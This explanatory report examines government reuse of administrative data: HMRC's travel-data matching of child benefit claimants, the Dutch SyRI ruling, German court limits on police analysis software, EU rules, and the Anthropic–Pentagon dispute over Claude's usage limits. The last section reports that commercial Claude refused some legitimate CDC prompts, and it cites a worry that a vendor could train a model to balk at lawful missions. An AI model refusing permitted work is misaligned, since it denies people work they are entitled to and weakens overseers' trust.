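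Immigration law requires airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators to send passengers' details to the Home Office before they travel. HMRC asked about using this data in 2021, and by 2023 the two departments had settled on section 56 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets listed public bodies share information to act against fraud on a public authority. HMRC needed a statute because its staff commit a crime if they disclose a taxpayer's information without legal authority. The travel data had no comparable protection. According to HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the Home Office, the Home Office relied on a minister's common law power to pass on information.

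Each week HMRC sends the Home Office a list of claimants with their names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compares the list with its passenger records and tells HMRC which claimants seem to have left the country for more than 12 weeks, along with their travel dates and destination. HMRC staff then open an enquiry.

The match gives HMRC travel data and gives the Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, a list of families on child benefit. The Home Office has agreed to let only the matching team see the list, to destroy it within three months and to ask HMRC before passing it to anyone else. The memorandum isn't legally binding, although data protection law still applies. It notes that the Home Office could ask for permission to share the list in future. There is no public evidence that immigration officers have used the list.

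### From a careful pilot to 23,794 suspensions

The Digital Economy Act requires a pilot, which HMRC ran in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office had warned that travel data alone could not show where someone lived, so experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for each matched person. If the person still had a job in Britain, HMRC did not suspend the claim. It suspended the other 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible. A board co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury then recommended a wider rollout.

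HMRC changed the process before the rollout began in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time. It thought the payroll check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. For people who had travelled to most European countries, it also replaced a short form with a 14-page letter containing more than 70 questions. The Home Office's search had also widened from the previous 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had started.

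The National Audit Office counted the outcomes as of April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The two groups of valid claims in the rollout total 14,156, or 59%. People cleared by payroll records in the pilot never lost any money, but those cleared in the rollout had already had their payments suspended.

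Neither count of valid claims is exact. After the scandal broke, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without documents, so some of the 8,829 may not have been eligible. HMRC also ends payments to people who don't reply, some of whom may have been entitled to the money. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility in the pilot.

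### Why the travel data was wrong

Passenger data records an intention to travel, so it can show a departure for someone who checks in but does not fly. The Detail, a Belfast news site, found that this had happened to a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The match also used only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have come back. The Home Office could not use border data to correct the passenger lists, because Britain collects none on people leaving and its data on arrivals was not in the systems the Home Office uses for sharing.

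Northern Ireland had a particular problem because many people there use Dublin airport and drive home across an open border. About 800 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland. Privacy International's *HMRC 'function creep' means spying on your travel plans to block benefits* recounts a Guardian report about a mother who HMRC believed had moved permanently to the Netherlands, although she gave birth in Belfast the following year. The longer search period made such mistakes more likely. In some cases, HMRC was investigating a claim for a child born after the supposed emigration.

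In Telangana, software often attached a record to the wrong person. Most of the British errors described so far instead involved an incomplete record of the right person's journey, so better name matching would not have fixed them.

The missing payroll check, the focus of most reports of the affair, would not have prevented most of the wrongful suspensions. It eventually cleared 5,327 people, fewer than two-fifths of those with valid claims, and it can't help people who are self-employed or not working. Even in the pilot, which included the check, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. Stopping payments before questioning claimants did more harm than omitting the check. HMRC had assessed the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden".

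HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, since a member of staff decided on each suspension. But staff involvement did little to protect claimants, because without the payroll check, an inexperienced employee had little evidence to weigh against the Home Office's record.

### What HMRC changed, and what it saved

Calls from claimants rose through October, and The Detail and the Guardian published the first cases. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. By mid-November it had run a simpler payroll check on the open cases and restored payments to the 5,327 people it cleared. It also apologised, extended its deadlines and offered compensation. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. HMRC cited this as a sign of low impact, but families have to complain to receive any compensation.

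The scheme restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 in late April. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. HMRC checks payroll records first and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. The Home Office includes ferry and rail journeys in its travel data. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, welcomed the auditors' findings in a September letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other benefits, is considering whether to use travel data too.

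HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, both based on the pilot. The £60 million is roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, more than two and a half years of payments for a family with two children. Most of it must therefore be money that HMRC expects it would otherwise have paid in later years. Counting that money is reasonable because some people would have kept claiming, but others would have reported the move or stopped qualifying anyway.

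Privacy International calls the scheme function creep, because governments expanded the collection of passenger data to fight terrorism, not to check benefit claims. The scheme partly fits Koops's definition. Parliament openly passed the power to share data against fraud, and a board formally reviewed the pilot. But the public could not read the memorandum until January 2026, months after the suspensions began. HMRC also decided at a staff workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check, and did not tell the board. The board's role was to review whether the departments could lawfully share the data, while HMRC decided how to treat a family after receiving it.

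### What SyRI could link

Dutch agencies were linking records long before SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) received a legal basis in January 2014. In 2005, a project called Waterproof compared water consumption with the registered living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, presumably because unusually low or high use might mean that a claimant lived elsewhere or had an undeclared partner. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the work into a closed system they called the "black box".

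The fullest account of SyRI is the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020). Two or more public bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI on a project, usually covering one neighbourhood. These bodies included municipalities, the benefit agencies, the tax administration and the immigration service. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, property, debts, pensions, education funding, fines, permits and benefits. Health data was limited to whether someone had insurance.

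A government-designated agency combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then compared each record with a "risk model", a list of indicators that each earned points, with more for less likely circumstances. The government gave the example of two claimants who had registered at different addresses but lived together. If a person's points exceeded a threshold, the agency restored the name and sent the record to analysts at the labour inspectorate. The analysts discarded some cases and issued a "risk report" on each of the rest. These reports could stay in a register for two years.

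The police sat on the steering group that advised the minister. They could not request a SyRI project or add their own files, but they could ask for risk reports they needed for their duties. A detective could therefore learn that the software had flagged someone as a likely benefit cheat without that person knowing, because the law did not require anyone to tell people about a risk report unless they asked.

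SyRI was rarely used. Five projects started after 2015, in Rotterdam (twice), Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and Eindhoven. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only to so-called problem districts. The organisations that sued said that the projects had produced no results, and the newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet caught any fraudsters. The judgment gives no count of cases found.

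### Why the Hague court struck it down

Human rights and privacy organisations sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Article 8 lets a state interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to that aim.

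The judges accepted much of the government's case. They reasoned that fraud weakens public support for social security and that the state should use new technology against it. They noted uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They also rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI had not worked, holding that Article 8 did not require the state to prove beforehand that it would.

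The court found SyRI disproportionate, partly because of its secrecy. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" and used no self-learning software. The judges assumed for the purposes of the ruling that it used none, but they could not check how the model worked, and the law left room for self-learning methods later. People named in a risk report could not effectively contest it either. The judges were also concerned that SyRI might link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, and they could not tell whether the inspectorate's human review removed such bias.

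The other main failure was that no independent body reviewed the agencies' combined data in advance. It was hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use, yet each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members all had an interest in catching fraud. The court did find the stated purpose of fighting fraud specific enough, so SyRI did not fail purpose limitation simply because many agencies took part.

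On 5 February 2020 the court declared the SyRI provisions to have no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. But the court left in force the section that lets agencies exchange data against fraud, and it refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It also said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, so a more open system with outside review might be upheld. The judges accepted that weak privacy protection could make people less willing to give the state information, a fear that American patients later described in the Medicaid case.

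### The tax authority's blacklist and the childcare scandal

Later that month the Dutch tax administration shut down another system, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (fraud signalling facility), in which staff had recorded suspicions of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that this blacklist had included more than 270,000 people, many of them wrongly, and that staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk. In 2022 it fined the tax administration €3.7 million.

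The same administration caused the childcare benefits scandal. For years it accused parents of fraud over mistakes as small as a missing signature and ordered them to repay everything they had received. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes. The software that scored applications for risk gave parents with a foreign nationality a higher risk score. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

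The blacklist and the scoring software were separate from SyRI, though people often confuse them with it, and striking down SyRI would not have helped the parents. Both tools ran inside one agency, mostly on information it already held, so rules about sharing records between agencies would have missed much of the harm.

### A new law for sharing with the police

The Dutch lower house passed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, a bill for broader data sharing, in December 2020, the same month a parliamentary inquiry reported on the childcare scandal. The data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1* recounts that the Senate passed the bill in June 2024, after substantial amendments and advice from the Council of State that the changes largely met its requirements. The act took effect on 1 March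 2025.

The act gives a legal basis to four existing partnerships:

- the Care and Safety Houses, which deal with problems such as domestic violence, youth crime and severely confused behaviour;
- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which work against organised crime;
- the Financial Expertise Centre, which protects the financial system from crime;
- an "infobox" on criminal and unexplained wealth.

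The Dutch government argues in *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) that agencies had been unsure what they could share and that information was fragmented. This is a fair point, particularly about the Care and Safety Houses, because a social worker and a police officer may each know only part of what is happening in a violent home.

The police have a much larger role than they had under SyRI. The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) makes them full members of the Financial Expertise Centre, alongside prosecutors, the tax administration, the central bank and others. Members must supply the types of data the rules specify when the partnership needs them, unless they have weighty reasons to refuse. They may use the results for their own public duties if those duties are compatible with the partnership's purpose.

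Several safeguards respond directly to the Hague court's ruling. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain its indicators to the public, and it may not use an algorithm whose results nobody can trace and check. A person must review each automated result before the partnership passes it on. If a record is wrong, the partnership must correct it and tell the organisation that supplied it, so the mistake does not remain in the original file. The SyRI law had no published indicators, and HMRC had no equivalent duty to explain its match.

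The act does less about independent review. Each partnership must have a committee that assesses whether new kinds of data processing are lawful, but the partnership's members set it up and its role is advisory. The court had objected to SyRI's steering group on similar grounds. Outside auditors' findings go to the data protection authority, but only after the processing has begun.

According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, opponents of the act, including FNV and the national council that represents benefit claimants, called it the "Big Brother law". Both organisations had taken part in the SyRI case. One objection is that banks and other private companies can join a partnership. The act bars the tax administration from giving them its data. Another objection is that the government could create further partnerships without a new act of parliament. A later bill, on which the Council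 of State advised in Staatscourant (2023), would let the minister do so only in urgent situations.

### Press coverage in one country, a court in the other

British claimants could see that something was wrong because their payments stopped. They telephoned HMRC more than 22,500 times, contacted their MPs and talked to journalists, and the suspensions ended less than three months after they began. Most of the Dutch residents whose records went through SyRI never knew about it, and those visited by an inspector might not have connected the visit with a risk score. Organisations had to challenge the law itself, and the court ruled six years after the law took effect.

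The Dutch court case took longer than the British response, but its result was more binding. The Dutch state could not bring SyRI back without new legislation, and when it wrote a law on data sharing for other purposes, it had to address the court's criticisms in the text. HMRC had stopped voluntarily and could restart when it chose. It resumed exchanging data with the Home Office in mid-December 2025, before the auditors had begun their investigation.

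## Germany's constitutional limits on police use of administrative data

Over four decades, Germany's constitutional court has ruled on when one public body may use data another has collected, a more general question than the Hague court's ruling on SyRI, a single Dutch system, addressed. Under the German rulings, a police force can't simply connect to the housing-benefit register, though in some cases it could obtain part of the data.

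### The census ruling of 1983

In 1982 West Germany passed a census act that required everyone to answer questions about their work, main source of income, home and rent, or face a fine. Municipalities could use the answers to correct their population registers, and the statistical offices could pass individual answers, without names, to other authorities that needed them for their duties. The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) accepted the census but struck down both provisions.

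The judges read a right to "informational self-determination" into the constitution's protection of dignity and personal freedom. People may in principle decide who receives their personal data and what happens to it. Parliament can restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only with a clear and proportionate law. When the state compels people to give data that identifies them, the law must say precisely what the data is for. The judges also observed that no piece of data is insignificant once computers can link files. They warned that citizens who don't know what the authorities have recorded about them may stop going to protests.

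On this reasoning, data held by the housing office is not automatically available to the police, though both belong to the same state. German authorities have a constitutional duty to assist each other, but the court held that the law must protect people against new uses of their data even when one authority asks another for help. In the unabridged German judgment, posted by the civil liberties site freiheitsfoo (2013), the court used the phrase *informationelle Gewaltenteilung*, or informational separation of powers, only about towns, which had to keep their statistics offices apart from their other departments. Lawyers have since applied it to the state as a whole.

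The court also made the practical point that a census needs truthful answers, which people may not give if they expect other offices to read them. The judges objected to a law that tries to "combine what is generally incompatible", meaning anonymous statistics and decisions about individuals. India's apparent plan to collect data for its census and its population register together would be hard to justify under this ruling.

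### The re-collection test

The 1983 ruling required a legal basis for each new use of data but did not settle how important the new purpose had to be. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) set a standard for this in a case about the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the national investigative police.

The authority that collected data can reuse it as a lead without fresh justification if it is pursuing the same task and protecting the same interests. Any other use is a change of purpose. Parliament may allow one if it passes the test of "hypothetical recollection", which means that if the police did not already have the data, the constitution would let them collect it now, for the new purpose, by equally intrusive means. For example, if officers tap a phone to prevent a bombing and hear the suspect admit to shoplifting, they can't use the recording to pursue the shoplifting, because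 they could not lawfully tap a phone for that offence.

The test compares the importance of the two purposes, not the strength of the evidence. The original wiretap required facts that pointed to a danger, but officers who want to reuse the recording for an equally serious case need only a specific lead. The court was stricter about data from bugged homes and hacked computers, where every new use requires facts that point to a danger.

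One judge dissented in part, objecting to the rule that data may be put to new uses only for equally important interests. The separate opinion is available through GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of surveillance. Under the rule, police must sometimes ignore a crime they already know about. Without it, though, a phone tap that a judge had approved because lives were at risk could supply evidence for any petty offence.

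In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court applied the test to exchanges between the police and the intelligence services. It also found that data mining in a joint database made the intrusion more serious, and in 2023 it had to decide how much more serious.

### What the police in Hesse could search

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from Palantir, the company that built ELITE for American immigration officers. The police call it hessenDATA, and in 2018 the state parliament passed a law to cover it. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the program automatically copies the police's law enforcement database, crime prevention database and general case management system, and updates the copies regularly. It also uses phone connection records, the contents of seized phones and internal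 police messages. It searches all of this data for connections between people, groups, objects and events.

At the hearing in December 2022, Hesse's interior ministry reported that 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, the police were taking precautions against future crimes, not responding to a particular danger. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had never used it.

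hessenDATA did not collect welfare records automatically. But the police could ask to connect other public bodies' data within the limits of the law, and neither state's act excluded data from authorities outside the police.

Even the police's own files covered many people whom nobody suspected, because the case management system includes people who report crimes, witness them or have traffic accidents. The ministry told the judges that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because having a record in it made a person involved. A single query for all the mobile phones near a mast could add around 100,000 pieces of data.

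### Why linking lawful data needs its own justification

Hesse argued that its police had lawfully obtained all the data in the platform, and the court did not dispute this. The court also accepted that the software served a legitimate aim and could produce evidence that officers could not find as effectively by less intrusive means.

However, the judges held that analyzing the data interferes with people's rights separately from collecting it, because the analysis can create knowledge that no single file contains. An accident report, a witness statement and a phone record may each be harmless but together show where someone goes, whom they know and how they live. The software may also add assumptions based on mere correlations. The court noted that purpose limitation dates from a time when people compared files by hand, and the work involved limited what the police could learn.

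The seriousness of this new interference depends on the data and the method. It is less serious if the law restricts the platform to the police's own data, excludes witnesses and bystanders, requires officers to add files by hand or allows access only to a few trained users. It is more serious if the platform includes biometric data or connects to the internet. A search for a known suspect's name is less serious than an open search for unusual patterns, and using a program to score how dangerous individuals are is among the most serious uses.

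The court matched the weight to what the police must show before they use the software:

| What the law lets the software do | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Combine wide-ranging data by almost any method and build profiles of people | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or vital infrastructure |
| Work with data and methods that the law has restricted | Either an identifiable danger and a considerable crime to prevent, or an interest as weighty as those above |
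| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly | Compliance with purpose limitation |

An identifiable danger requires facts about the particular case. They must indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are involved, so that the police can mostly confine the measure to them. General experience, such as the belief that burglars tend to strike again, isn't enough.

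Both states had put almost no limits on the data or the methods, so their laws had to meet the strictest standard. The laws required only a "justified individual case", which fell well short. Hesse argued that its police did not use all their powers. The judges answered that they had to assess what the law allowed, even if the technology could not yet do it. A vague law makes function creep easier, because a system can expand with each software update without anyone having an occasion to object.

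German law required police to label data with its origin, but witnesses at the hearing agreed that in practice nobody did. When police analyse data that another authority collected, that always counts as using it for a changed purpose, so a housing record in hessenDATA would need the re-collection test. Without a label, neither the officer nor the software could identify the record as one that needs the test.

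The court voided Hamburg's provision. It let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that included a written explanation in each case and a ban on data from phone taps and undercover agents. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation that backed the Hesse complaint, reports that the court upheld the complaint "in large parts". That is a fair description, but the ruling covered only precautionary searches. The court did not examine the use of the software against existing dangers, or whether the police had respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued those points fully enough.

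### Self-learning systems

The judges treated artificial intelligence as a particular risk. Ordinary software applies a search profile an officer has chosen, but a self-learning system can refine that profile or create its own, and people may be unable to trace how. If a private company or a foreign state supplies the software, outsiders might also manipulate it or access the data unnoticed.

The court allows police to use such systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the difficulty of checking them. But if a state wants to let officers run a limited form of data analysis before any danger is identifiable, its parliament must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

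A language model would probably count as self-learning even though its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The court was concerned that nobody can easily check conclusions that come from training instead of programmed rules. A model also makes very open searches easy. An officer could ask it who in a district seems likely to turn violent, without naming anyone or knowing of any plan.

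### Housing records for a burglary and for an attack

Suppose the tenant Ana lives in Germany and the police are looking for her brother, a burglary suspect. Germany's Social Code makes benefit records confidential, with exceptions. If the police ask, the housing office can give them basic details about a named person, such as an address or employer. It can release fuller records only if a judge orders it and the case involves a serious crime.

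Ana's address easily passes the re-collection test, since officers could get it from the population register or a neighbour. Her conversation with the assistant, in which she said her brother was sleeping on her sofa, is a harder case. The police could have asked her about this, but German criminal procedure lets a suspect's sister refuse to testify. The test should count heavily against taking the answer from the conversation log, because officers would then obtain without her agreement what they could not have compelled her to say.

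The police could not lawfully copy the whole register. The other tenants' records contain no lead to this burglary, and loading them into a platform with few legal limits would require a danger to life or to something equally important. A burglary normally threatens property. This one is also already over, and Hesse's law covers preventing crime, not investigating past offences.

Suppose instead that the police have messages in which a named man says he will attack a railway station this weekend, and they know he is staying with a friend who receives housing benefit. Because lives are at risk and the police know the likely target, time and attacker, they could lawfully use far more intrusive methods, such as tapping his phone. The test therefore allows them to have the friend's record and very probably the conversation log. They could also check the register for other addresses linked to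 the man. They could not keep the whole register for later cases, because the attack would justify only data that might help prevent it. If they had only a general fear of attacks that winter, they would not have an identifiable danger and could not search the register in this way.

### The European rules

European law is more permissive than the German constitution about reusing data for a new purpose. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of purpose limitation, and Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must consider when judging whether a new use is compatible with the original one: the link between the purposes, the context in which the data was collected, its sensitivity, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. A housing office would have difficulty showing that a burglary investigation is compatible with collecting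 data for rent payments.

The GDPR allows personal data collected for one purpose to be transferred for an incompatible purpose if a national or EU law authorises the transfer and is necessary and proportionate to protect one of the aims in Article 23. These include national security, defence, public security and the prevention and prosecution of crime. The GDPR leaves governments to write such laws, but in Germany the constitutional court's tests largely determine what they may contain.

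Once the police have the record, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Police may reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. They must also distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses, which is easily lost in a pooled case file. Neither law covers intelligence services when they act for national security, which EU law leaves to each country.

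The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems rather than records. It bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It classes several other police uses as high-risk, along with systems that decide eligibility for public benefits. High-risk systems need risk assessments, logs and human oversight. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("The new DNA of police law"), concludes that police analysis tools already regularly fall into the high-risk class.

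The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Ukraine may copy this exemption. The exemption does not cover hessenDATA, because police work does not count as national security. It also would not cover a single system that served both a benefits office and an intelligence service. The supplier of such a system would have to comply with the act, although the intelligence service's own use would still be exempt.

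The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for police and welfare systems until December 2027 at the latest. The act had already given public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

### New laws and the argument over Palantir

Germany's legislators responded to the 2023 ruling with more laws. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("New game, new luck"), describes a wave of state and federal bills and notes that the court had asked for improvements without rejecting the method, as in nearly three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' data. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. VeRA also runs on Palantir software, as does North Rhine-Westphalia's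 system. Baden-Württemberg passed its law in November 2025, after its police had signed a contract with Palantir.

The federal government wants similar powers. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* ("Ducking the questions of the digital age"), Rohrbach (2026) criticises the BKA and federal police drafts for leaving questions of discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. Another draft would add sections 98d and 98e to the code of criminal procedure, letting investigators run biometric searches and automated analysis to solve past crimes, which Hesse's law does not allow. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* ("The state as a digital vassal"), Brüning (2026) objects that the thresholds are too low and that officers would not need a judge's approval. This draft could matter more to Ana's brother than the state laws.

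The 2023 ruling let legislators choose between strict conditions for powerful software and looser conditions for limited software. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The analysis forgets nothing"), can't see why legislators have made so little use of the limits the court described, above all limits on which datasets to include. A law could, for example, expressly bar welfare records from police platforms.

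Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("Unconstitutional super-database"), goes further than the court has. He argues that permanently pooling data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious interference even before anyone runs a search, and that the current laws are unconstitutional because they set neither storage periods nor thresholds for storing someone's data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) gives his argument some support, since it found the BKA's rules on keeping data partly unconstitutional. If the court adopted his view, access rules alone could not make a platform like hessenDATA constitutional. By September 2026, two of the new laws faced constitutional complaints, which may give the court a chance to rule on his argument.

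Politicians have argued more about the supplier than about the data. North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister, Herbert Reul, whose own police use Palantir, has called for a European alternative (Schalamon 2026, *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*). The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has not ruled Palantir out despite warnings from security experts (Joswig 2026, *Dobrindt hält Thiel die Tür auf*, "Dobrindt holds the door open for Thiel", Palantir's co-founder). Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* ("Transparent citizens, dependent state"), wants open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law. A European program would reduce the risk of foreign access that the judges mentioned, but it could still build the same profile of Ana.

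### Whether separated data costs lives

Reul calls it "wahnsinnig", or mad, to give up modern technology that could prevent crime. When Hesse justified its 2018 law, it cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people in several German cities between 2000 and 2007. The police did not identify the killers until 2011. Hesse argued that the case showed how badly information flowed between separate police systems, each with its own users and purposes. India gave a similar reason for building NATGRID after the Mumbai attacks.

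Poor information flow hampered the NSU investigation, but there were other failures. For years, detectives looked for the killers among the victims' families and business contacts, most of whom had Turkish roots. Software that linked the detectives' files would have combined records based on the same mistaken suspicions. Germany's domestic intelligence agencies also had informants close to the group, but hessenDATA does not use those agencies' data. The argument includes no reason to think that benefit records would have helped.

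Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* ("A new operating system for the state"), argue that the extra steps police software removes can be a check on the state. An officer who has to write to the housing office must explain what the record is for, and someone outside the police can refuse. A kidnapping victim could die in the hours this takes, which is a reason to have an office that answers urgent requests at any time of day. That would save most of the hours without giving the police a copy of the register.

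Plots that nobody has noticed are harder cases, because the court's strictest threshold requires facts about a particular danger, and the police want software partly to discover dangers they have no facts about. Under the ruling, they may search for signs of such dangers only if the law tightly limits the data and the methods. They may therefore miss some plots that a wider search would have revealed, though nobody knows how many. Police in Hesse use their platform in 14,000 cases a year, which shows that officers find it useful, but not how many crimes they would have failed to prevent without it.

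## Contract limits on a general model: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Germany's limits on police software come from its constitution and bind every force, whichever company supplies the program. In the United States, Anthropic tried to set its own limits on its model Claude, which it sold to civilian agencies and to the Defense Department, called the Department of War by the Trump administration. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. The company refused, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal work. Two courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's ban.

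### Who used Claude, and on what terms

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the contracts and sets out facts that neither side disputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the GSA, which runs the shared USAi platform, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Civilian agencies also came to use Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

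Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version had a looser policy, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon's policy included the two exceptions from the start, but only as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

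The commercial version could be too strict even for civilian work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

For people whose records a civilian agency holds, the surveillance exception was the more important of the two. On its face, it stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to search those records for information about Americans on a large scale, which made it a rough contractual form of purpose limitation. It didn't stop any agency from handing over its files.

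### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would override a supplier's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

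On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to accept. If it did not, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, which the government had never before applied to an American company.

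The GSA removed Claude from USAi on the day of the president's order, and Veterans Affairs suspended access the following week. Neither agency was involved in the dispute over weapons. When civilian and military agencies depend on the same supplier, an office that pays benefits can lose a tool because of a dispute between the supplier and the military.

### Who should set the limits

Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how their armed forces fight and can vote them out, but they can't vote out Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to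 call.

The Pentagon also has to trust whoever trains the model. At a May hearing reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". If a company objects to some lawful missions, it could train its objections into the next version, and the Pentagon might find out only when the model failed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

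Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, explains that the Pentagon buys Americans' location, browsing and social media data from private companies, and that AI can combine these data to infer, for example, that someone belongs to a particular mosque. Germany's constitutional court requires a separate justification for combining data in this way, and Anthropic was trying to get part of that protection by contract.

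On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise.

The argument about reliability is easier to accept than the argument about the law, since any manufacturer may say what its product is unfit for, and tests can show whether the manufacturer is right. Under the argument about the law, a company would make up for what Congress has failed to do, and even the EFF writes that no one wants to leave this job to big technology companies. But the Pentagon's reply works only if someone outside the department enforces the "lawful" standard. The EFF argues that the government has a long history of illegal surveillance based on doubtful readings of its own powers, with too little supervision by judges.

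### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, review decisions under one of them. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the other law. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing while it considered the case. The two courts issued their final rulings a month apart.

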